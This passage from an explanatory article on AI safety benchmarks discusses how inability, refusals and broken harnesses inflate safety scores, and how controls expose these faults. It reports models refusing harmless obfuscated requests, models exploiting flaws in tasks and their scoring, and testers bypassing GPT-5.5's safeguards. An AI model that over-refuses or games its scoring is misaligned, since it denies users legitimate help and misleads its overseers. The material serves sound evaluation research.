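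The third outcome, no useful action, depends only partly on ability. When Tang and colleagues gave the models a prompt that required less confirmation from the user, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of no useful action rose from 38.0% to 51.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 37.7% to 34.5%. The category also includes some reasonable behaviour. In 98 of the 2,390 cases that the software put in this category, the agent asked the user what to do, but the reference safe action was something else, such as tapping a particular button. AutoGLM accounts for 31 of these cases, and counting them as safe would raise its safe rate from 19.0% to 23.5%.

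Two people who work in product operations also labelled a sample of the actions, without seeing each other's labels or the automatic scores. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative actions and 85.0% of 40 borderline ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.781 for the representative actions and 0.748 for the borderline ones. People can apply the three categories fairly consistently, but these figures don't measure how often the software agrees with them.

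### What does an agent score for doing nothing?

Running an agent that does nothing shows how much credit a benchmark gives for inactivity. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) reports this baseline for the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. These impossible tasks make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

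An agent that returns only empty replies passes all of them without looking up any rules. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The GPT-4o agent's score could in principle have come entirely from tasks that an empty reply also passes. Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. When a task had no valid answer, the language model that judged the replies accepted an empty one as correct.

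Both benchmarks measure ability, but the impossible tasks in τ-bench test restraint. An agent that does nothing always passes them, just as it would pass the payroll test.

In their checklist for benchmark developers, Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the score of a trivial agent as a baseline. They report that an agent that does nothing scores 0% on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. A safety benchmark rarely has a baseline of zero, so its developers should also list the tasks that the idle agent passes. When a real agent passes one of those tasks, a tester needs further evidence, for instance from the transcript, that the agent recognised the rule.

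### What does a judge score for always answering "unsafe"?

In R-Judge, another benchmark, a model reads records of other agents' work and judges whether each one is unsafe. Here the equivalent of an idle agent is a model that gives the same answer every time. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated what such a model would score.

R-Judge's main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model finds. Let π be the share of records that are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its answer is correct only for the unsafe records, so its precision is π. This gives:

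F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2π / (1 + π)

In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The constant answer would score higher on a benchmark with a larger share of unsafe records, reaching 0.947 if 90% were unsafe.

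Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the model's accuracy on unsafe records and its accuracy on safe records. A model that labels every record unsafe gets all the unsafe records right and all the safe ones wrong, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

The difference matters for real models too. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of the safe records, and its published rates imply an F1 of about 0.70. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of them but had almost the same F1, 0.702, because it missed more of the unsafe records. Balanced accuracy was 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for o3-mini.

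### Failed attacks that count as safe

Wang and colleagues also examined agent benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which gives a model harmful tasks and scores how much of each it completes. A model that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of 18 models, 0.89, and the second-lowest score on a test of scientific knowledge. The AgentHarm score alone doesn't show whether the model refused the tasks or couldn't do them.

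The injection benchmark InjecAgent shows how much can depend on the treatment of failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, and it resisted the injection in 37 of them. Its safety score depends on what the tester does with the other 184:

| Treatment of invalid outputs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 37 / 116 | 31.9% |
| Count them as safe | (37 + 184) / 300 | 73.7% |
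| Count them as successful attacks | 37 / 300 | 12.3% |

If invalid outputs count as safe, Llama-3.1-8B ranks above Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores 71.3%. If the tester leaves them out, Gemini scores 71.0%, more than twice Llama's score. Less capable models produced more invalid outputs, so counting invalid outputs as safe favours them.

Other results suggest that AgentHarm measures more than inability. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between models' AgentHarm safety and their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful questions. The jailbreak test requires no tools, so difficulty with tools can't explain a good result there. AgentHarm safety also had almost no relationship with how often a model refused harmless questions, which is evidence against blanket refusal as the explanation. But the 95%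 interval for the jailbreak correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The result also excludes models that couldn't complete AgentHarm's tool procedure.

Developers can't safely substitute one of these benchmarks for another. The audit found that R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm rank the same 18 models differently. With seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed worse at recognising safe records in R-Judge (correlation −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks and also found no evidence of a consistent ranking. Some disagreement is expected, because the benchmarks test different behaviours.

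### Harmless requests as a control

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful ones. To expose this, testers can add a benign arm, a set of harmless requests that go through the same procedure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, did this for a common type of attack, in which the attacker obfuscates a harmful request to get it past a model's safety training. They paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar themes, and sent both sets to four small open models in plain text and in obfuscated form. They define the harm gap as:

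harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Obfuscated: harmful refused | Obfuscated: harmless refused | Obfuscated: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
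| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

When requests were obfuscated, Llama refused harmless ones as often as harmful ones, while Qwen still distinguished between the two. A test with only harmful requests would miss this difference and make Llama look slightly safer, because it refused 99% of them and Qwen refused 91%. Obfuscation also raised Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 38% to 91%, and its refusals of harmless requests even more, from 1% to 63%. The same test would show only the first increase, so Mistral would seem to become much safer when an attacker obfuscates a request.

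The harm gap is closely related to balanced accuracy. If a refusal counts as the answer "unsafe", then:

balanced accuracy = (1 + harm gap) / 2

Llama's gap of zero therefore corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as a judge that always answers "unsafe".

Neither measure replaces the two refusal rates. Mistral has a gap of 0.37 on plain requests but seldom refuses anything, while Tülu has a gap of 0.45 on obfuscated requests but refuses nearly half of all harmless ones. The gaps are similar, but Mistral needs to refuse more harmful requests and Tülu needs to refuse fewer harmless ones.

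A gap of zero can also have more than one cause. Llama could read most of the obfuscated text, so inability to read doesn't explain its refusals. But with another form of obfuscation, Mistral refused all 200 requests, and a separate check showed it couldn't read any of them. Zhang and colleagues left its harm gap undefined in that case. Testers therefore need to check that a model can understand the input before interpreting a refusal as a judgement about harm. Llama's gap with this other obfuscation was 0.18, so the result of zero applies to a specific combination of model and obfuscation.

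A test that uses only harmful requests can't show whether a model refuses all obfuscated text or judges each request by its content. The difference matters to anyone trying to improve the model, even if refusing all obfuscated text is a sensible policy. A developer might argue that it is, because few legitimate users send such text, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. They also compared versions of the model from successive stages of a published training recipe. Refusals of obfuscated harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance, while the harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46, an improvement that a test without benign requests would have missed.

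All four models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to frontier models. The benign arm is just as useful for a larger model, and it only requires rerunning the requests with harmless content. For the delete guard, the harmless-file test already serves as the benign arm.

### Scoring the task and the safety together

Most benchmarks lack such a control. Li and colleagues classified 40 agent-safety benchmarks published up to March 2026 by how they treat useful work:

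| What the benchmark measures | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Safety only | 24 |
| Safety and usefulness, reported separately | 12 |
| Safety and usefulness in one score | 3 |
| Refusals of legitimate requests | 1 |

Separate averages for safety and task completion help, but they don't show how often the same run was both safe and useful. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and stays safe in 60% of all its tasks. The share it completes safely could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. To find out, a tester has to check both criteria on each run.

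*OSGuard* applies both checks to each of its 45 tasks. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed all of them, 28 safely (62.2%) and 17 unsafely (37.8%), so none of the safe results came from inability.

The paired checks also changed the verdict on a guardrail, a second model that reviewed each action before the agent took it. With the guardrail, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, which would count as progress on a benchmark that measured only safety. But safe completions stayed at 28. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had previously been safe. So few changes are weak evidence about guardrails in general.

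Requiring an agent to complete the task can be unfair if it stops for a good reason. For example, asking the user may be the best response to a request that conflicts with a company rule. *BARC-Bench* therefore gives deferral its own category, alongside safe completion and unsafe action. An attempt counts as a deferral only if the agent asks the user for clarification or a decision and has done nothing unsafe beforehand.

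The main score in *BARC-Bench* gives the same credit for deferring as for completing the task, so an agent that asked a question every time would score 100%. GPT-6 Astra avoided violations in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, compared with 37.3% for Claude Fable 5.1, but these rates don't show whether it completed more tasks safely or asked more questions. *BARC-Bench* acknowledges that its main score measures the avoidance of harm and not completion.

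A benchmark could combine these approaches by recording four outcomes: safe completion, deferral, unsafe action and no useful action. It would also need tasks where the user has already given all the necessary permission. An agent that asks for permission on those tasks is being unhelpful, and one that asks on every task probably isn't responding to the risk.

### When inability is real protection

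An agent that can't press the payment button causes no harm, and neither does one that never opens a malicious page. The harmless rate is therefore the right figure for estimating the present model's harm if deployment closely resembles the test. For a while, inability may be more dependable than good judgement, because an attacker can't persuade a model to do what it can't do. But inability protects only against harms that require the agent to act. If an agent's job is to cancel a fraudulent payment, doing nothing lets the harm happen.

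Tang and colleagues call this kind of harmlessness brittle because it may disappear as the model improves. In Liao and colleagues' tests, for example, attacks succeeded more often on Claude Opus 4.5 than on Opus 4, partly because the newer model was more capable. WASP, a web-agent benchmark cited by Li and colleagues, describes much of the current protection as "security by incompetence".

The protection can also disappear while the model stays the same. In the screenshot experiment, the models took the unsafe action three times as often when they could see the screen. A new tool, a clearer prompt or a higher step limit could have a similar effect.

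Extra attempts alone may be enough. PhoneSafety scores one action, but a deployed agent that misses a button can often try again. Suppose that every try has the same unsafe rate u and no-useful-action rate f, independently of earlier tries, and that the agent stops once it takes a safe or unsafe action. The chance that it takes the unsafe action within k tries is:

u × (1 − fᵏ) / (1 − f)

With AutoGLM's rates, this is 9.5% for one try and 27% for five, and it approaches 33% (1 minus the agent's conditional safety) as the number of tries grows. These figures are only illustrative, because a real agent may repeat the same mistake or leave the page. Still, a low unsafe rate on a single action can greatly understate the risk over a whole task.

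A safety claim based on inability should specify the model version, tools, prompt and number of attempts it covers. If any of these changes in a way that could help the agent act, the developer needs to repeat the test before relying on the claim again. Tracking how often the agent takes no useful action, alongside how often it acts unsafely, gives some warning. If the agent fails to act less often and its unsafe rate doesn't rise, it is making safe choices in situations where it used to fail. If the unsafe rate rises as the failures disappear, the earlier harmless results probably depended on inability.

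## Why do broken evaluation harnesses tend to report safety?

A fault in the harness can also produce a harmless outcome. If the connection drops before the model replies, there is no harmful reply to detect, and a simple scoring program will mark the item as safe. Whether the error makes the model look safer or less safe depends on the program's default score for a missing result.

### One item's path through the harness

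A typical harness loads each item, calls the model, parses the reply, passes it to a judge and adds up the verdicts. This sketch measures how often a model complies with harmful requests:

```python
def harmful_rate(items):
    harmful = 0
    for item in items:
        try:
            reply = parse(call_model(item.prompt))
            if judge(item.prompt, reply) == "harmful":
                harmful += 1
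        except Exception:
            log.warning("item %s failed", item.id)
    return harmful / len(items)
```

The `try` block keeps one dropped connection from ending a run that takes hours. But `harmful` starts at zero and rises only when every step works, so an item that fails along the way adds nothing to `harmful` while still counting in the total.

| Step | Fault | What the program does | Effect on the item |
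|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Part of the item file is missing | Never sees the missing items | Drops out |
| Call the model | The request times out | Logs a warning | Counts as harmless |
| Call the model | The reply is empty | Asks the judge, which finds no harm | Counts as harmless |
| Parse | The reply has the wrong format | Logs a warning | Counts as harmless |
| Judge | The judge's service is down | Logs a warning | Counts as harmless |
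| Judge | The judge writes "Harmful." instead of "harmful" | Finds that the two don't match | Counts as harmless |
| Add up | One machine's score file is missing | Adds up the other files | Drops out, or counts as harmless if the total is fixed |

The mismatched spelling is the worst of these faults because it discards a correct verdict of harm, and perhaps every such verdict in the run. Like the empty reply, it produces no warning.

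Dropping items instead of counting them as harmless can still bias an evaluation, because the dropped items may have something in common. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with training data in *Safety for Whom?*. They told a model to refuse each of about 40,000 prompts, most of them requests for political manipulation, and kept only the replies that a filter recognised as refusals. A single attempt left 8,009 prompts (19.88%) without an accepted refusal, and the usual method silently discards such prompts. Retries with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79. An evaluation that dropped those 8,009 prompts would lose the ones the model was least likely to refuse, so its refusal rate would probably rise.

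### 5%, 7.1% or 35%

Suppose a harness sends 100 harmful requests and gets 5 harmful replies, 65 safe ones and 30 errors. The harmful rate depends on what the team does with the errors:

| Treatment of errors | Calculation | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Leave them out | 5 / 70 | 7.1% |
| Count them as harmful | (5 + 30) / 100 | 35% |

If no items had failed, the rate of harmful replies on these 100 items would have been between 5% and 35%. The 7.1% figure assumes that the 30 failed items would have produced harm as often as the others, which means about two more harmful replies. That may be far too low. Detailed instructions take longer to write than a refusal, so a time limit could cut off mostly harmful replies. If 12 of the 30 would have been harmful, the rate is 17%.

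A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not the missing results. For 5 harmful replies out of 70, the 95% Wilson interval is 3% to 16%. Adding items would narrow it, but with 10,000 items and the same share of errors, the missing results would still leave a possible harmful reply rate of 5% to 35%.

Retrying the failed items narrows that range. If 25 of the 30 work the second time and four of those replies are harmful, the totals are 9 harmful replies and 5 errors, so the rate is between 9% and 14%. Retries suit technical faults such as timeouts. If the model keeps producing malformed output, the team should report that as part of the model's behaviour.

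Malformed output is common on the injection benchmark InjecAgent. In their audit of agent benchmarks, Wang and colleagues ran 22 models on the same 300 cases, and the share of valid outputs varied by model from 38.7% to 100%. They also published a range for each model. The widest, shown in the previous section, is 12.3% to 73.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the table gives three others.

| Model | Valid outputs | Resisted, invalid left out | Resisted, invalid counted as successful attacks | Resisted, invalid counted as safe |
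|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 274 of 300 | 98.9% | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 of 300 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |

Sometimes the range is narrow enough to show which of two models scores higher. DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than o3-mini under all three treatments, so its 26 invalid outputs don't change their order. GPT-4.1-nano ranks second of the 22 models if the invalid outputs are left out, but eighth if they count as successful attacks.

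On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues also excluded any model that gave a valid verdict on fewer than 90% of the records. This rule removed GPT-5, which gave valid verdicts on only 20.1%, so invalid output isn't confined to weak models.

A harness can compute both ends of the range in two lines:

```python
lowest = harmful / planned
highest = (planned - safe) / planned
```

Here `planned` is the number of items in the benchmark, not the number of results the program found, and `safe` counts only items that a judge has labeled safe. A missing score file therefore widens the range instead of going unnoticed. If the team's limit is 10%, a range of 5% to 35% is neither a pass nor a failure, so the harness should report an incomplete run.

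### Twelve defects in one study

Few researchers publish the faults in their own instruments. Zhang and colleagues list twelve from their study, which compared refusals of harmful and harmless requests in obfuscated form. Several of these faults concern a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input.

| Defect | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1. For the first weeks, the software measured refusals of obfuscated requests with no plain-text rate for comparison | Models look safer |
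| 2. Attack benchmarks send no harmless requests | Models look safer |
| 3. The jailbreak judge counted replies as successful attacks if they weren't refusals | Models look more dangerous |
| 4. The refusal judge counted an echo of the prompt as a refusal | Models look safer |
| 5. Harmful requests were longer, so a probe could pick them out by length | Distorts the probe |
| 6. A significance test approved the probe for 14 of 15 forms of obfuscation, but a stricter control left two | Distorts the probe |
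| 7. The software stored an unmeasured value as "false" | Models look safer |
| 8. The comprehension check marked nearly perfect decodings as failures | Models look safer |
| 9. The researchers trained and tested a probe on the same requests | Distorts the probe |
| 10. A required screening step never ran | Models look safer |
| 11. Nobody had checked whether models understood the harmless requests as well as the harmful ones | Leaves a gap in the records |
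| 12. The software kept individual verdicts for only one of three conditions | Leaves a gap in the records |

The software recorded whether a model had decoded each obfuscated request. For some forms of obfuscation, the decoding probe was too unreliable to use, so the software wrote "false", the same value it wrote when a model had failed to decode the text. A model that can't read a request can't help with it, so these entries made the attacks look weaker than anyone had shown them to be. Zhang and colleagues traced a band of results to this default. Their software now has a third value for "not measured", but later code has to distinguish it from "false". Python code usually marks missing data with `None`, and a line such as `if not decoded` treats `None` the same as `False`.

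The echo problem arose because the researchers had instructed their judge, GPT-5 mini, to count mere repetition of a request as a refusal. Small models often respond to an obfuscated request by repeating it. When the researchers gave the judge 1,500 obfuscated prompts in place of replies, it classified every one as a refusal. Appending the same text to a real reply changed the refusal rate by at most nine percentage points, so the judge went wrong only when a reply contained nothing but the repeated prompt.

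An echo doesn't show whether the model would have helped, so the researchers recalculate the harm gap without echoes and withhold a result if the gap moves by more than its margin of error. In the condition that inserted invisible characters between letters, the gap was 0.69 without the echoes, 0.17 with all of them counted as refusals and 0.24 with none counted as refusals. With lookalike letters, the obfuscation used for the study's main results, the three figures were within 0.04 of each other.

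Zhang and colleagues had written and tested this screen and described it as a requirement, but the program that produced the results didn't call it. The screen needed a verdict on each harmless request, and one experiment was run before the software saved those verdicts. When the researchers later applied the screen to that experiment's nine results, it rejected four. The omission wasn't visible in the files because they didn't record which checks each result had passed. A harness could store a list of passed checks with each result and block publication of any result whose list is incomplete.

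### Is safety really the default?

Zhang and colleagues believe the direction of their errors was not a coincidence. They argue that a broken safety evaluation reports by default that no attack succeeded, and that this result gives nobody a reason to look for a bug.

The researchers' count of defects only modestly supports the claim about defaults. Seven of the twelve defects biased a safety result, and six of those seven made models look safer. If both directions were equally likely, six or more of the seven would make models look safer about 6% of the time. The seven also come from a single project, and the researchers classified them themselves.

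Uneven scrutiny can leave mostly faults that exaggerate safety, even if a harness has no default result. Suppose, hypothetically, that a harness has ten faults that exaggerate danger and ten that exaggerate safety. Alarming results make people check the logs, so they find eight of the first ten but only two of the others. Of the ten faults that remain, eight exaggerate safety. In a real example from the study, no odd result exposed the missing comprehension check, which came to light only because a reader asked about it.

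Some faults instead make models look less safe than they are. The jailbreak judge in the same study flagged 61% to 70% of replies to ordinary harmless requests as successful attacks, though these requests contained no attack. On harmful requests, the attack success rate it reported was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate. The judge counted an attack as successful unless the model refused, and the researchers decided not to publish any attack success rates.

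Missing work can also count against a system. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 100 everyday tasks in up to five kinds of agent software. Some safety criteria require the agent to do something, such as write a plan to cover a child's school pickup, so an agent that writes nothing fails them. In 940 of the 84,600 attempts, the agent failed every criterion, which the paper treats as a sign that it left no work to grade.

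These attempts were concentrated in a few combinations of model and software. Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed every criterion in 18.9% of its attempts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and at least one safety criterion in 26.0%. In the other four kinds of software, its rates were at most 0.4% and 13.4%. Missing work probably explains most of the difference, but the published totals aren't enough to tell whether the model, the software or the infrastructure caused it. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, leaving out the attempts that failed every criterion lowers the safety-failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8%.

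ShellBench's judge may also exaggerate danger. When people graded a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, they agreed with 81 of its 84 safety passes but only 10 of its 17 safety failures. However, one of the benchmark's defaults makes results look safer. An attempt at a task with no safety criteria can't fail on safety but still counts in the total, so the overall safety-failure rate of 17.1% is lower than it would be if those attempts were excluded.

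Faults in tests of ability can also push scores either up or down. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a book chapter for WildClawBench, a benchmark of long tasks. The agent read the chapter and stopped. The harness's own check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the harness still gave it a perfect score. In AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, Shao and colleagues found a task whose inconsistent configuration can force a score of zero whatever the agent does.

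What these cases have in common is that a program which counts events treats a missing result as a non-event:

| What the metric counts | What a missing result becomes | How the system looks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies or successful attacks | No harm | Safer |
| Explicit refusals | No refusal | More dangerous |
| Safety requirements met | Requirement not met | More dangerous |
| Dangerous tasks completed | Task not completed | Safer |
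| Mistakes, deducted from full marks | No mistakes | Better at whatever the test measures |

Broken harnesses tend to report safety because many safety tests count harmful outcomes, so an error that keeps harm from being recorded looks like a safe result. If a team counts confirmed safe outcomes instead, errors look like danger and somebody investigates them, but there are also more false alarms.

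### When failure is the reassuring result

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do serious damage, for instance by having it try to break into a simulated company network. The score counts successes, and a low score suggests the model is safe, so anything that stops the model from finishing the task makes it look safer.

The harness itself often prevents a model from showing what it can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the software used compaction, which preserves important information as the record of the work grows. Software without compaction would have understated the model's ability. The token budget matters just as much. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in one hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model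 processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit.

Under-elicitation is the failure to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI calls it a measurement failure when it is avoidable, and recommends describing a score that is still rising with the budget as a lower bound. Under-elicitation is harder to correct for than missing results. In the example with 30 errors, the harmful rate could not exceed 35%, because the other 65 items had run without producing harmful output. A weak harness can hold back the model on every item, so the results set no useful upper limit.

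Refusals can similarly make a model look less capable than it is. A refusal is the desired result on a test of harmful requests, but it lowers the score on a capability test, even though an attacker who gets past the model's safety training might still be able to use the ability. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report how many items refusals affected. Tasks that nobody could solve, because a file is missing or a tool is unreliable, also make the model look less capable.

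Even an accurate low success rate may not be reassuring. An attack that works in 2% of attempts, at $5 per attempt, costs an average of $250 per success, which many attackers could afford. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure it.

Tests of safeguards have the same problem, because a weak attack makes any safeguard look strong. Testers at the UK institute used a coding agent to build software for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The software kept a successful bypass in place across messages and reused it on other requests. The bypass worked on all the malicious hacking requests the company had supplied. A test limited to simple prompts could have missed this bypass, and its result would have applied only to simple prompts.

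Capability scores can also be too high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then read the successful runs and found that some had exploited flaws in the tasks or their scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Failed runs need the same review, because a model that lacks the skill and one whose tools stopped working both score zero.

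## How can a test show that it was able to fail?

When a laboratory finds no trace of a substance, its instrument may be broken, just as a safety test that records no harm may be unable to detect it. Scientists check for this with a positive control, a sample they know contains the substance. If the instrument doesn't detect it there, they discard the results and look for the fault. They also run a negative control, a sample they know doesn't contain the substance, to catch an instrument that always reports finding it.

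The paper strips that forensic laboratories use to identify body fluids have a built-in control. A control line appears when the sample has travelled along the strip, whether or not the fluid is present. It doesn't show that the chemicals at the test line still react. A control checks only the steps it shares with the real test, and the same limit applies in software. Laboratories measure several known quantities to learn how small an amount an instrument can detect.

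### Three controls for one test

Ge and colleagues built positive controls into Doc2Harness, a benchmark in which language models write the software that surrounds a coding agent. Nineteen models each wrote three versions from a specification. The benchmark then used a scripted model to run each version through 328 test cases, which checked the requests the software sent to the model, the files on disk, the exit code and the printed output.

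In the symbolic-link test described earlier, a pass means only that the outside file's content never appeared in the requests to the model. Three kinds of control rule out other reasons for that absence:

| Control | What the script does | What must happen | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Reads an ordinary file with the read tool | The content appears in the requests to the model | File content never reaches the place where the test looks |
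| Same form | Opens the same link through the shell | The outside file is readable | Nothing could have leaked, with or without a safeguard |
| Reverse | Reads a link to a file inside the workspace with the read tool | The content appears in the requests to the model | The software rejects every link, or can't read files |

Each control keeps the test's files and scenario and changes only the input or the route to it. The link test needs no separate channel control because the reverse control already requires file content to reach the model.

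The same-form control would penalize software that protects the file better than the specification requires. The specification restricts the read tool but not the shell, so software that blocked both would fail the control and lose the mark. That may be acceptable in a benchmark about following a specification. A team testing its own sandbox should use a route that no safeguard covers, such as opening the link from the test code.

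At least one control applies to 130 of the 328 cases (40%). Of these, 114 have one control, 15 have two and one has three. Cases can share a control, and the most widely shared one, which confirms that a link to an outside file is readable, covers six cases. Ge and colleagues added controls only where they considered them necessary, which left 198 cases without any. A test that requires a visible effect often needs no control, because software that does nothing fails it anyway.

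### Fail or inconclusive?

In Doc2Harness, a case with controls passes only if its own assertion holds and every control passes. If a control fails, the benchmark records the case as a failure. The controls themselves earn no marks.

The rule is easy to defend in this setting. The specification required a working read tool, so a broken one is the model's fault. Leaving such cases out of the score would create a loophole. Suppose a program passes eight of ten security tests, but the controls fail for two of the eight:

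| Treatment of the two cases | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Ignore the controls | 8/10 = 80% |
| Leave the cases out | 6/8 = 75% |
| Count them as failures | 6/10 = 60% |

If the two cases would have failed with a working read tool, excluding them because the tool is broken raises the score from 60% to 75%.

But a plain "fail" doesn't show whether the software leaked a file or was unable to read one. One fault can also produce several failures. If the most widely shared control fails in all three of a model's versions, six passes can become failures in each, which lowers the model's score by up to 1.8 percentage points. By comparison, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8 Max, in second and third place, are 0.8 points apart.

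Ge and colleagues don't report how many passes their controls overturned, so readers can't tell how much the rule affected the ranking. They report that every version of the software failed 56 cases. A mistake in the test setup that kept a control from ever working would also make every version fail, and the published totals don't show whether this happened.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) checks whether the simulated tools in four agent benchmarks behave as documented. When the checker can't observe the relevant state, it records a separate verdict, "untestable", and keeps the item in the total. For tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark, 96 of 180 checks were untestable, so readers can see that more than half gave no answer.

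The separate verdict also helps testers find their own mistakes. In an audit of 12 more tools, three were untestable because the checker crashed whenever an argument was a list. Recording "fail" would have attributed the checker's fault to the tools, and recording "pass" would have hidden it.

A team can keep the cause visible and still block the release. This function returns one of three verdicts, and the build can go red for anything except "pass":

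```python
def verdict(test, controls):
    if test == "failed":
        return "fail"
    if test == "passed" and controls and all(c == "passed" for c in controls):
        return "pass"
    return "inconclusive"
```

The second condition needs `controls` on its own because `all` returns true for an empty list. Without that check, a test whose controls were all missing would still pass.

### Watching a test fail first

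The easiest control is to write the test before the safeguard and confirm that the test fails, as programmers do in test-driven development. For the delete guard, the developer would run the payroll test before connecting the guard and see the file disappear. The reason for the failure matters, because a failure caused by a misspelled function name doesn't show that the test can detect a deletion.

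That observation can become outdated as the code changes. The team can repeat it automatically by keeping a run without the guard in the suite:

```python
def test_control_guard_off(tmp_path):
    workspace, payroll = make_files(tmp_path)
    model = ScriptedModel([delete("../payroll.csv")])

    with patch("agent.guard.check", return_value=ALLOWED):
        run_agent(workspace, PROMPT, model=model)

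    assert not payroll.exists()
```

The control makes the same request as the payroll test, but a mock allows it and the assertion is reversed. In the language of mutation testing, it is a permanent copy of the mutant that always allows the request. The two results together are much more informative than either alone:

| Guard on | Guard off | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| File survives | File disappears | The guard prevented the deletion |
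| File survives | File survives | Inconclusive, because nothing could delete the file |
| File disappears | File disappears | The guard failed |
| File disappears | File survives | The two runs differ in some other way |

The first row doesn't rule out a guard that blocks everything. To rule that out, the team needs a reverse control, which is a request the guard should allow, such as one to delete `drafts/../notes.txt`. This path contains the same two dots but stays inside the workspace.

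A tester who inherits an old test can create a case that should make it fail. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for a tau2-bench tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. The tool's documentation says the line must be active, but somebody had disabled the check. They replayed five of the benchmark's reference solutions with the faulty tool and with a repaired one, and no verdict changed because none of the solutions adds data to an inactive line.

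They then altered 1,120 reference solutions to suspend the line before the purchase. Only 312 verdicts differed between the faulty and repaired tools. The other 808 tasks failed with both tools because suspending the line broke unrelated requirements. When they also reactivated the line after the purchase, all 1,120 verdicts differed. The fault could therefore change the evaluator's verdict, but the evaluator gave full marks to the faulty tool and failed the repaired one. The control worked only once the altered run differed from a correct one in just one way.

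### Planting a violation

A tester can also check the scoring rule separately by giving it finished results with known faults. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes agents that operate a computer, recommends testing a checking program with four kinds of result and uses the example of a sales report that must include figures for each region. The table adds equivalents for the payroll test.

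| Sales report | Payroll test | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No report | The payroll file is gone | Reject |
| A report without the regional figures | An empty file has replaced the payroll file | Reject |
| A complete table | The payroll file is unchanged | Accept |
| A chart with the same information | The payroll file is unchanged, and the agent has left a note explaining why | Accept |

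The second row is a near miss, which breaks one requirement and meets the rest. The payroll test's original assertion would accept it.

Planted faults can expose missing preconditions as well as weak rules. Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects in simulated tools, and their checker missed most of them. In 29 of 33 misses, a rule covered the defect but none of the checker's test calls triggered it, so adding more rules wouldn't have helped.

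Checking a test with a known correct answer is just as useful. All six controls failed in an early version of *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching agent failures. The evaluator had accidentally removed the true location of each fault from the list of eligible answers, so every method scored zero. Even a method that had been given the correct answer scored zero, which showed that the bug was in the evaluator.

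Catching every planted violation still leaves some uncertainty. If a scorer catches all n violations, and they are a random sample of the kind that matters, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

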